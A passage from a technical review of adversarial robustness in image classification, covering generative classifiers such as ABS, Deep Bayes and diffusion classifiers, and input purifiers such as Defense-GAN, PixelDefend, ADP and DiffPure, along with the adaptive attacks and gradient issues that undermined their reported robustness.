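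Under the ℓ∞ limit, ABS kept only 8% accuracy. Rounding each pixel to black or white raised this to 77%, but it also raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so rounding, rather than ABS, accounts for much of the 77%. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't flip them. Photographs have few such pixels. Rounding also made ABS much weaker under the ℓ2 limit, because it turns a small change to a grey pixel near the threshold into a large one.

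Different attacks fooled the classifier on different images. Under the ℓ2 limit, its accuracy was 85% against Latent Descent alone and 83% against the label-based Boundary Attack alone, but 80% against all the attacks combined.

### An attack through the latent search

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, found a way to get gradients through the search. They let the search finish, take five gradient steps backward from the final latent code, then take five steps forward and differentiate only through those. This works because every step of the search uses the image again.

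Chen, Xie and Zhu tested the new attack on their own version of ABS, which distinguished only 3s from 5s, using 100 images with pixel values from −1 to 1. With latent codes of 32 numbers, the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the model was 5.34 under the Latent Descent attack and 3.90 under the new one. With codes of eight numbers, the averages were 6.16 and 4.85. Earlier attacks had therefore overestimated the model's robustness by more than a quarter. Even so, they judged its robustness comparable to that from adversarial training.

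Longer latent codes made ABS easier to fool. The generator for 3s could reproduce a 5 well when the code had 32 numbers, but not when it had eight. Chen, Xie and Zhu attribute this to "holes" in the latent space, codes that generate pictures unlike anything in the training class. Restricting the search to codes that were common in training did not help significantly. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, identifies the same problem with more complex images, where overly powerful generators can produce images outside their domain.

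A better generator is not always a better classifier, because the generator for each class has to be flexible enough to reproduce every image of that class but too limited to reproduce images of the others. For handwritten digits, a wide range of flexibility meets both requirements.

### Why natural images are harder

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) traces this kind of failure to likelihood, the quantity that generative models are trained to maximize.

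A likelihood model can be thought of as a compression scheme in which more probable images take fewer bits. The CIFAR-10 models that Fetaya and colleagues trained needed about 3.5 bits per colour value, or roughly 10,800 bits per image. Knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is 0.03% of the total. A model can therefore ignore the class with almost no penalty in training, and it can gain far more by modelling grass or sky slightly better. Trained on likelihood alone, their model classified 96.9% of MNIST images correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding a classification loss raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 83.2% but reduced the likelihood.

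The same imbalance makes wrong answers hard to detect. With ten classes, a lead of about 14 in log-likelihood gives 99.999% confidence, but the log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands and varies by far more than 14 between images. A picture of a cat therefore isn't an outlier in likelihood under the truck class, even when the model confidently classifies it as a cat.

Fetaya and colleagues also tested blends of image pairs from different classes. On MNIST, the model gave the blends low probability, and only 0.5% of the paths between two digits stayed above the threshold for rejecting unusual images. On CIFAR-10, every blend from 1,179 pairs stayed above the threshold, even though it rejected about 21% of real test images. The blends were slightly more probable on average than the real images.

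An attacker can exploit this. The Boundary Attack starts from an image of another class and moves toward the original while keeping the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues adapted it to evade the rejection threshold as well. The adapted attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 perturbation of at most 33/255, but on no MNIST image with a perturbation of at most 1.5. A gradient-based attack adapted in the same way succeeded on at most 6% of the CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look robust.

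MNIST digits were placed on CIFAR-10 backgrounds to test whether the digits or their plain backgrounds made MNIST easy. The classifier still reached 98% accuracy, but it again assigned blends of two images as much probability as real ones. The difficulty comes from large amounts of image detail unrelated to the class.

A nearly perfect model can still be easy to attack, as Fetaya and colleagues proved with a constructed example. To give it concrete numbers, imagine two classes of points in a space with 100 dimensions:

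- 1% of class A lies in a ball of radius 1, and the other 99% lies in a shell around it that is 0.1 thick.
- 0.1% of class B lies in the same ball, and the rest lies far away.

A point in the ball is ten times as likely to belong to A as to B. But a model that describes B perfectly and spreads A evenly over the ball and shell together would classify every point in the ball as B. In 100 dimensions, the ball makes up only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.007%, of the combined volume, so the model puts 0.007% of A there, compared with 0.1% of B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model, the usual measure of how much they differ, is only about 0.02. Yet almost half of the data are A points in the shell, and an attacker can push any of them into the ball by moving it at most 0.1. The move makes the point more probable under the model, so a check for improbable inputs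 would not catch it.

The example shows that a model can have a good average likelihood and still have this flaw, because errors in regions where data is rare barely change the average. An attacker can deliberately choose inputs from those regions. The example doesn't show that real image models have the flaw.

### The attack on Deep Bayes

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) proposed Deep Bayes, a faster generative classifier that keeps the encoder and does not search for latent codes. In the version they found most robust, the encoder generates ten random latent codes for each class. For each code, one decoder reconstructs the image and another predicts the label. The score for a class combines the reconstruction error, the label loss (the cross-entropy between the predicted label and that class), and two terms for the probability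 of the code. A separate detector rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual.

Fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the main tests used MNIST and the two-class task of telling airplanes from frogs. To handle all ten classes, Li and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from VGG16, an ordinary trained network. They reported that the generative classifiers were generally more robust than comparable ordinary ones. On airplanes and frogs, for example, the best version kept 83.9% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

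They considered gradient masking unlikely because black-box attacks did worse than white-box attacks. On MNIST at 0.3, SPSA left 79.0% accuracy and PGD left 29.7%. But the classifier's random scores also weaken SPSA, so this comparison can't rule out masking. In their own tests, PGD with momentum reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 4.97%, which shows that much of the accuracy left by plain PGD was due to the weakness of the attack.

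*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how Tramèr and colleagues then broke the defense.

1. They noticed that existing attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero on MNIST even at a limit of 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey and erase the digit, so the attacks must have been failing.
2. More PGD steps and more latent codes did not help, but a few thousand random perturbations brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. The cause was the classifier's own randomness. It misclassified unperturbed images 5 to 10% of the time when they ran it repeatedly. With a 5% error rate, submitting the same picture 14 times gives about an even chance of at least one error.
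3. They compared the terms of the score across classes. Only the label loss differed much from one class to another.
4. They ran PGD on the label loss alone, using 100 latent codes instead of ten to average out the randomness. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.
5. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. To evade it completely on CIFAR-10, they changed each image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class. This succeeded every time.
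6. On MNIST, the attacked images that evaded the detector worked in about 90% of runs. When the researchers fixed the random draws, which did not affect clean accuracy, the attack succeeded on every image.

The third step explains why the defense failed. The reconstruction error was supposed to tie the answer to the content of the image, but it was nearly the same for every class. In practice, the label decoder determined the answer, and it is an ordinary network whose input codes come from another ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the classifier modeled only the image's VGG16 features, which an attacker can manipulate directly, rather than the image itself.

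The attack does not transfer automatically to ABS, which has no label decoder and discards its encoders. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their methods would work on other generative classifiers.

### Denoising error as a stand-in for likelihood

Diffusion models generate photographs far better than VAEs do, so they offer a stronger test of the idea. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and a conditional one also receives the class label. To classify an image x, one mixes it with random noise n at many noise levels t, giving x_t = a_t · x + s_t · n, and measures how well the network predicts n when it receives each label:

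error(y) = average over t and n of w_t · ‖predicted noise(x_t, t, y) − n‖².

The numbers a_t, s_t and w_t are fixed for each noise level. With the right label the network knows what kind of picture is under the noise, so it should predict the noise better. Up to a constant, −error(y) is a lower bound on log p(x | y), and the classifier uses it in place of the true value:

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−error(y)) / Σ_c exp(−error(c)).

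The classifier's answer depends on small differences in error between classes. If the error is 100 for "cat" and 103 for "truck", the classifier is 95% confident in "cat", but a change of about 3% in either error is enough to reverse the order. The bound may also be looser for one class than for another, which can make the comparison wrong even when the true likelihoods would give the right answer.

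The method needs one pass through the network for each combination of class and noise level, so ten classes and 1,000 noise levels would take 10,000 passes per image. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed the last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of classes. They found that using far fewer noise levels, which makes the likelihood estimate rougher, had little effect on clean accuracy but significantly reduced robust accuracy.

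### How robust are diffusion classifiers?

The first results were poor. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) computed the likelihood of each class by solving a differential equation instead of averaging denoising errors. Their classifier reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as an ordinary network. They attacked it with PGD, using adjoint gradients that they checked against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU, so they attacked only 216 images. Accuracy fell to 0% under both the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and the ℓ2 attack at 0.5.

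This model correctly gave blended images a lower likelihood than real pictures, so the problem with blends can't fully explain the lack of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is that Euclidean distance between pixels is a useful measure of similarity for MNIST digits but not for photographs. The second is that their model's latent space has as many dimensions as the image, whereas robust generative classifiers may need a small one. The nearest-neighbour classifier's 53% on MNIST fits the first explanation, and the effect of code length in ABS fits the second.

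Chen, Dong and colleagues reported much better results with denoising errors. They first analysed an ideal diffusion model, one with the lowest possible error on both the training and test images, and it kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. But such a model in effect stores every test image with its correct label and compares the input to the stored copies, so a slightly perturbed image is still closest to its own original. The result confirms that the argument for generative classifiers works when the model is perfect, but it doesn't show that training can produce such a model. Their trained diffusion classifier kept 35.94% accuracy.

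They then added a cleaning step before classification. Over five gradient steps, it changes each colour value by a total of up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, without using a label. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The table gives its accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

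| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The 35.94% accuracy is the most informative figure about generative classification itself, because the diffusion classifier is differentiable and AutoAttack can use its exact gradients. It is well above the earlier model's 0%, but about half the adversarially trained network's accuracy. Most of the improvement to 75.67% comes from cleaning, which gave an ordinary network 71.68%. Replacing that network with the diffusion classifier added only four points under ℓ∞ attacks.

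The results against unfamiliar attacks are more favourable. The adversarially trained network was not trained on StAdv and failed almost completely against it, while the diffusion classifier, which trains on no attacks, lost no accuracy. But StAdv may also be poorly suited to attacking the diffusion classifier, especially since small colour changes make that classifier misclassify more than half of the images.

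The reliability of the 75.67% figure depends on how accurate the attack's gradients were. The cleaning step already uses a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore used BPDA with the identity as their main attack. They could compute exact gradients only for a version with a single cleaning step, where the exact-gradient attack left 69.53% accuracy and BPDA left 69.92%. They concluded that BPDA is sufficient. The close match is good evidence for one step, but the full defense uses five, and the identity can become a worse approximation as the number of steps grows. The rise from about 70% with one step to 75.67% with five could reflect better cleaning, a weaker attack, or both.

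They also tried an attack that made the perturbed image probable, so that cleaning would leave it alone, and it was slightly less effective than BPDA. The gradients varied little between runs, much less than in a standard diffusion purifier, though consistent gradients can still be wrong.

The cleaning step also draws a random noise level each time it updates the image. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that this greatly improved robustness compared with using all the levels, and they attribute the improvement to randomness smoothing out local optima. The improvement could also come from the attacker not knowing which levels were drawn. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this, because it cites a drop to 16.8% accuracy for diffusion purifiers after controlling the randomness. That figure doesn't apply directly to the Robust Diffusion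 Classifier, but the same test would show how much of its accuracy depends on the attacker not knowing the draws.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists diffusion classifiers as one line of research but uses diffusion models differently, to supply images and internal representations for adversarial training. The resulting classifier needs no diffusion model at test time, so AutoAttack can test it like any other static network.

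## Does projecting the input onto a GAN, autoencoder or energy-based model remove the attack?

In the Robust Diffusion Classifier, cleaning the image accounted for most of the robustness and helped an ordinary network almost as much. Input purification only cleans the image and leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can add it to a network already in use. Before diffusion models, researchers tried several other generative models as purifiers.

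### The manifold argument and its gaps

A 32×32 colour image is a list of 3,072 values, and most such lists look like static. Natural images take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface called the data manifold. A classifier learns only from images on or near this surface, so its answers elsewhere may be unreliable. According to the manifold argument, an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the surface, and moving the image back to the nearest point on it should undo the attack.

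Suppose natural digits lie on a flat 100-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. Projecting onto this surface keeps the part of a perturbation that lies along it and removes the rest. Random noise spreads evenly over all 784 dimensions, so projection leaves only about √(100/784), or 36%, of its ℓ2 length. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies entirely along the surface, and projection removes none of it. The defense then fails if the surface contains an image close to the original that the classifier gets wrong.

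The projection itself can also fail. A real generative model defines a curved surface, and finding the nearest point on it requires an approximate search. An attacker who knows how the search works can look for a starting image that leads it to the wrong point.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested the premise that attacked images are improbable. They trained a PixelCNN, a model that assigns a probability to any image, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. It gave attacked images lower probabilities than clean ones, but it did the same for images with random noise of up to 8/255. An ordinary network still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% of images altered by an iterative attack of the same size, so low probability alone doesn't explain the errors. The PixelCNN was also much better at detecting changes that lower an image's probability than changes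 that raise it, which an attacker could exploit.

### MagNet and Defense-GAN

Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image should lie closer to natural images. MagNet can also pick at random among several autoencoders for each image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that MagNet has separate parts for detecting attacked images and for repairing them. Meng and Chen reported that it resists attackers who know everything about the defense except its parameters.

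An autoencoder runs once and is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can backpropagate through it like any other layers. Athalye and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet as evidence that this is often enough to defeat a smooth preprocessor. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) measured 2% to 19% accuracy for MagNet on MNIST, across four classifiers and three white-box attacks. In several of these tests, the same classifier was more accurate without a defense. The measurements come from a competing team, but they are what one would expect from a defense whose gradients are easy to compute.

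Samangouei and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a search that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator G to turn random latent codes into pictures while a second network learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Defense-GAN cleans an image x as follows.

1. Draw R random latent codes.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x‖².
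3. Keep the code z* with the smallest error, and give the picture G(z*) to the classifier in place of x.

This is similar to the search in ABS, but it uses one generator for all classes. An ordinary network still chooses the class, without using the reconstruction error.

The restarts are important because the search often gets stuck. With 100 steps on MNIST, going from one restart to 20 raised accuracy from 70.4% to 99.7% on clean images and from 53.3% to 94.6% under a transfer attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Taking more steps makes the projection more exact, but not necessarily safer. With ten restarts, accuracy under attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce the perturbation as well as the digit.

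They reported 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under white-box attacks, using 200 search steps and ten restarts. They attributed this robustness to the search loop, because an attacker has to unroll it and backpropagate through every step. For one classifier, increasing the search from 25 to 200 steps raised white-box accuracy from 94.7% to 98.8%, which they interpreted as a gain in robustness.

Their own results suggest that the extra steps may instead have mostly made the gradients less useful to an attacker. They ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the maximum size, in both white-box and transfer form. The same classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under the white-box attack but 93.1% under a transfer attack. A transfer attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking.

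### Inside the generator's range, and against the real search

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN in two ways, which correspond to the two gaps in the manifold argument.

They first used reparameterization, which assumes a perfect projector, one that leaves any picture from G unchanged. To find a latent code whose picture is close to x and fools the classifier, they minimized

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

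where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance. Starting from the code closest to x, 50,000 steps took less than a minute per image and succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 perturbation was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same classifier without a defense. Even ideal projection would thus make the attacker's changes only 1.46 times as large. The true factor could be smaller, because this attack ignored images outside the generator's range that would project onto a misclassified picture.

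These images did not fool Defense-GAN as deployed. Its search is inexact, so it usually returns a slightly different image even when the input is already in the generator's range, and this small change is enough to undo the attack. A BPDA attack with the identity in place of the search reduced the deployed version's accuracy to 55%, with ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 4.

The real defense therefore held up better than the ideal one because its search made errors. This protection is unreliable, since improving the search would move the defense toward the ideal version, which fails on every image. The 55% is also only an upper bound. The search uses the image at every step, so the attack that Chen, Xie and Zhu used on ABS, which differentiates through a few steps around the final code, should also suit this defense. Samangouei and colleagues did not show that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10,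 where a generator has much more to reproduce.

### PixelDefend

PixelDefend needs no latent code. Its PixelCNN writes the probability of an image as a product,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ···,

taking the colour values in reading order, row by row. For each value, the network gives a probability to all 256 possible levels, based on the values before it.

The purifier visits the values in the same order and replaces each with the most probable level within a fixed distance of the original (16 for CIFAR-10). A red value of 100 can therefore become anything from 84 to 116. If 130 is the most probable level overall but 112 is the most probable within that range, PixelDefend chooses 112 and uses it to predict the next value. The procedure is greedy, so it never revises a choice. Song and colleagues also tried a standard gradient-based optimizer, which usually made the images less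 probable.

PixelDefend lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%. Under the strongest attack tested at 8/255, it raised accuracy from 0% to 46%, and combining it with adversarial training raised this to about 70%. These attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier.

Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by unrolling the purification. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computation on 100 images, the attack returned them unchanged. They took this as evidence that harmful perturbations are hard to find, but an attack that returns its input gives no information about the images around it. They also argued that, because the purifier and the classifier are trained separately, a change that makes an image more probable is unlikely to also make the classifier err. But with 3,072 values to change, an attacker can find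 changes that do both, even if most don't.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity instead of differentiating through the unrolled loop, and accuracy fell to 9% at the same limit. The identity approximates this purifier well because the purifier can't change any value by more than 16/255, so the cleaned image stays close to the input. When they put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network, the combination was no more robust than the network alone. The earlier gain from the combination must have come from a weak attack.

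### Long-run sampling from an energy-based model

An energy-based model assigns each image a number U(x), its energy, and treats images with low energy as more probable: p(x) is proportional to exp(−U(x)). Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used such a model to clean images with Langevin sampling, which repeats the update

x_{k+1} = x_k − (τ²/2) · ∇U(x_k) + τ · (random Gaussian noise).

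The gradient term pulls the image toward lower energy, and the noise keeps it moving. The defense ran for 1,500 steps with τ set to 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise alone would shift a typical colour value by about 0.01 × √1,500, or 0.39, roughly 12 times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

After infinitely many sampling steps, the image would be a random sample from the model and would retain nothing of the perturbation or the original picture. The defense therefore depends on an intermediate stage, when the sampler is still producing images similar to the original and can remove small details such as the perturbation while preserving the class. This works only if the images remain realistic over long runs. Hill and colleagues found that energy-based models usually drift toward oversaturated colours, and corrected this by changing the optimizer partway through training.

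Because each run ends differently, the classifier averages its scores over 150 runs. Hill and colleagues reported 84.12% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.3% for the same network without sampling. Accuracy was 78.91% under PGD on the classifier alone. It fell to 54.90% in their main test, which used BPDA with an identity approximation and EoT over 15 runs, with 50 attack steps and five restarts. Sampling for 100 steps or fewer gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

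Randomness can cause a borderline image to be misclassified, so they counted an attack as successful only if the average over 150 runs gave the wrong class. They also varied the number of runs used in the attack and found that its strength levelled off at 20 to 30 runs.

It is less certain that BPDA was the right attack. Hill and colleagues measured how fast two nearly identical images drift apart during sampling and found that the process is slightly chaotic, meaning that small differences grow exponentially. They present this as an advantage because an attacker cannot get informative gradients through a chaotic process. That explains why an attack would fail, but it doesn't show that no harmful perturbation exists. The final image must still depend on the starting image in some regular way, or the classifier could not get 84% of clean images right.

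Computing the true gradient would probably not settle the question, because it is a product of 1,500 Jacobians, which tends to explode in a chaotic system. Two earlier energy-based defenses had been tested by backpropagating through the sampling, but Hill and colleagues report that attacking the classifier alone was as strong or much stronger.

Attacks without gradients are possible but slow. The researchers report that 1,500 steps on 100 images took 13 seconds on one GPU, so one answer from 150 runs takes about 20 seconds. At that rate, a label-based attack with 10,000 queries would take over two days per image. Croce and colleagues listed this defense in 2022 but it was not one of the nine they attacked, so their study does not independently support the 54.90% figure. That figure is still an upper bound under one kind of attack, and what happened to a related but much shorter process is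 a reason for caution.

### Adaptive Denoising Purification

In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) wanted the same effect in far fewer steps. They replaced the energy with a network that learns the score, the direction in which an image's log-probability rises fastest. In training, the network receives an image x̃ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It learns to make x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) as close as possible to the clean image, so the score s(x̃) points toward a cleaner version.

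Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP) adds random noise to the input once and then follows the score without further noise:

x₀ = x + noise, x_t = x_{t−1} + α · s(x_{t−1}).

The method is "adaptive" because it chooses the step size α for each image. It takes a tiny trial step, measures how much the score changes, and sets α so that the real step should shrink the score by about 5%. The full defense repeats the process from ten random starts and averages the classifier's outputs.

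The initial noise is meant to mask the perturbation. Its standard deviation is 0.25, or about 64/255, which is eight times the attacker's limit of 8/255. Lee and Kim describe a trade-off for diffusion models, which clean images in a similar way, where too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the image's content. The table shows the same trade-off for ADP on CIFAR-10 with the same 8/255 limit.

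| Standard deviation of the added noise | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 86.34% | 57.73% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

Against an attack that ignores the purifier, accuracy is highest at a noise level of 0.10, at 87.13%, but BPDA cuts that accuracy by more than half. Yoon and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.25. Their main result, 69.71%, was measured there with 100 attack steps instead of 40.

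Several results suggested that BPDA was missing successful attacks. Without any added noise, ADP kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under the gradient-free SPSA. Yoon and colleagues took this as a reason to add noise, which raised accuracy under SPSA to 80.80%. But randomness also weakens SPSA, as it did in the tests of Deep Bayes. The 6.08% in the table is another sign, because adding a little noise should not destroy a defense that really has 76.87% robust accuracy, although the noise-free version used different step sizes. Accuracy also kept falling as the attack averaged over more runs, from 76.46% with one run to 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50.

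An attacker might also steer the image to where the score is close to zero, so that the purifier barely changes it. Yoon and colleagues tried a version of this, which left accuracy at 70.61%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still raises this concern, noting that the score can vanish at saddle points of the probability or at false zeros caused by network errors, and proposes minimizing the expected reconstruction error instead.

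Croce and colleagues found a simpler weakness, which is that an attacker can backpropagate through the whole process and doesn't need BPDA. Each run of ADP takes ten steps, with two forward passes through the score network per step, one of them to set the step size. One pass through the classifier follows, and all of these passes are differentiable. Yoon and colleagues listed a full-gradient attack among those they considered, but their table of adaptive attacks has no result for it. Croce and colleagues ran ten steps of an improved version of PGD, averaged each gradient over 200 random runs, and measured 33.7% accuracy on 1,000 images.

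Their attack used 2,000 runs of the purifier per image, not many more than the 1,500 in Yoon and colleagues' longest BPDA attack. Most of the drop seems to come from the better gradient. Extra averaging probably explains only a small part, since 50 runs gained little over 15.

The identity was the weaker choice because it passes gradients back as if every change to the input reached the classifier intact, when a purifier is meant to remove some changes. If each of ten steps keeps changes along the manifold at full size but multiplies changes off it by 0.7, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the off-manifold part is left at the end. The true gradient includes this shrinkage, so it is concentrated on changes that survive. The identity weights both kinds equally, so an attacker who relies on it uses much of the allowed perturbation on changes that the purifier will erase. This mattered less with PixelDefend,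 because the purifier had to stay close to its input. ADP first adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it, so the result can differ much more from the input. Ten steps are also few enough that the exact gradient neither vanishes nor takes up too much memory.

The classifier has 0% accuracy without ADP, so ADP kept some of its gain under this attack. But the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one could lower the 33.7% accuracy further. Croce and colleagues point out that even 33.7% is too low to compete with the best static models. ADP also takes 176 times as long to classify an image as the network it protects.

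## Does diffusion purification survive attacks through the whole process?

ADP follows a learned score for ten steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) replaced this with a full diffusion model in DiffPure, the purifier they introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure became the standard example of its kind, and several groups have attacked it.

### How DiffPure works

The noise level t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. DiffPure classifies an image x in three steps.

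1. Add noise up to a chosen level t*, giving x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. Here n is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* grows.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. Each small step removes some noise according to the network's estimate of the score, then adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The main choice is t*, which, like ADP's added noise, trades off removing the perturbation against preserving the object. Nie and colleagues found that as t* grew, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they used t* = 0.1, the first 100 of 1,000 noise levels. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) instead sets a separate t* for each image, based on the size of its score.

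Nie and colleagues supported the method with two theorems. The first shows that the distributions of noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become more alike as t grows. The second gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound equals the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, so it can't show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

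The noise also hides a perturbation less well than their sizes at each pixel would suggest. With the usual settings, the noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 43/255 relative to the image, more than five times the attacker's limit. But a typical PGD perturbation on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.08, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 along any one direction, including the perturbation's. So the perturbation is more than six standard deviations long, and removing it depends on the denoising network.

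### Where the adjoint gradients go wrong

To save memory, Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which recalculates each intermediate image instead of storing it. The method starts with the purified image at diffusion time 0 and works back to the noisy image at time t*.

The solver takes finite steps, and a backward step doesn't exactly undo a forward one. Suppose each purification step shrinks a value by 10%, so 1 becomes 0.9. Growing 0.9 by 10% gives 0.99, not 1. Over 100 steps, the recalculated starting value would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the true one. These errors make the adjoint method evaluate its Jacobians at the wrong images.

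When AutoAttack used these gradients, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, DiffPure had between 40.93% and 44.39% accuracy, depending on the classifier, and again beat the static models in the comparison.

Another experiment by Nie and colleagues suggested a different explanation for these scores. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one using the same diffusion model, clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%.

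### Direct gradients and a simpler attack

Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through a shortened version of the reverse process and compared AutoAttack with plain PGD combined with EoT. The table shows their DiffPure results alongside the original result.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Direct, through a shortened process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

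PGD was weaker than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but became much stronger once the gradients improved. ADP showed the same pattern with direct gradients, with 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD with EoT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing these defenses using PGD with EoT, with gradients through the full process if memory allows and through a shortened one if not.

AutoAttack's weakness here probably comes from returning to the best point found so far, which plain PGD never does. Against a randomized defense, that point may have scored best only by chance.

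Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a purifier that tries to preserve the input image's content by guiding each reverse step with the gradient of a distance to that image. Under BPDA, GDMP had about 75% accuracy with or without guidance. Under PGD with direct gradients, its accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance by squared pixel distance, and 6.88% with guidance by structural similarity. Guidance raised clean accuracy, but it also gave the perturbation another way to affect the result, which BPDA with the identity did not expose.

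*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this failure of BPDA to the changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images. These changes are structured and larger than those from blurring or JPEG compression, which leave clean images almost unchanged.

### DiffAttack

*DiffAttack* attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing gradients, memory use and randomness. DiffPure runs a deep network hundreds of times, so the gradient must pass through thousands of layers. To address this, the attack adds a loss that pushes each image in the reverse process away from the image at the same noise level in the forward process. It applies this loss at noise levels spread over the whole process, which worked better than applying it mainly at the beginning or the end.

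The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Gradient-free attacks were much weaker. SPSA and Square Attack both left accuracy above 80% on CIFAR-10, so a defender using them to check for gradient masking would have found no sign of a problem.

The extra loss probably didn't make much difference. Lee and Kim had reached 46.84% without it, and *ADBM* reports 45.83% for PGD with EoT and exact gradients from checkpointing. All three attacks compute a gradient directly through the purifier.

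### DiffBreak and the question of how many tries

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors even in code that was supposed to compute exact gradients. Rounding in some implementations could make the backward pass call the network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random runs, or failed to reuse the same noise in both passes, which matters for guided purifiers. No earlier implementation had included the gradient through the guidance itself, which requires second derivatives that standard software computes only if the programmer requests them.

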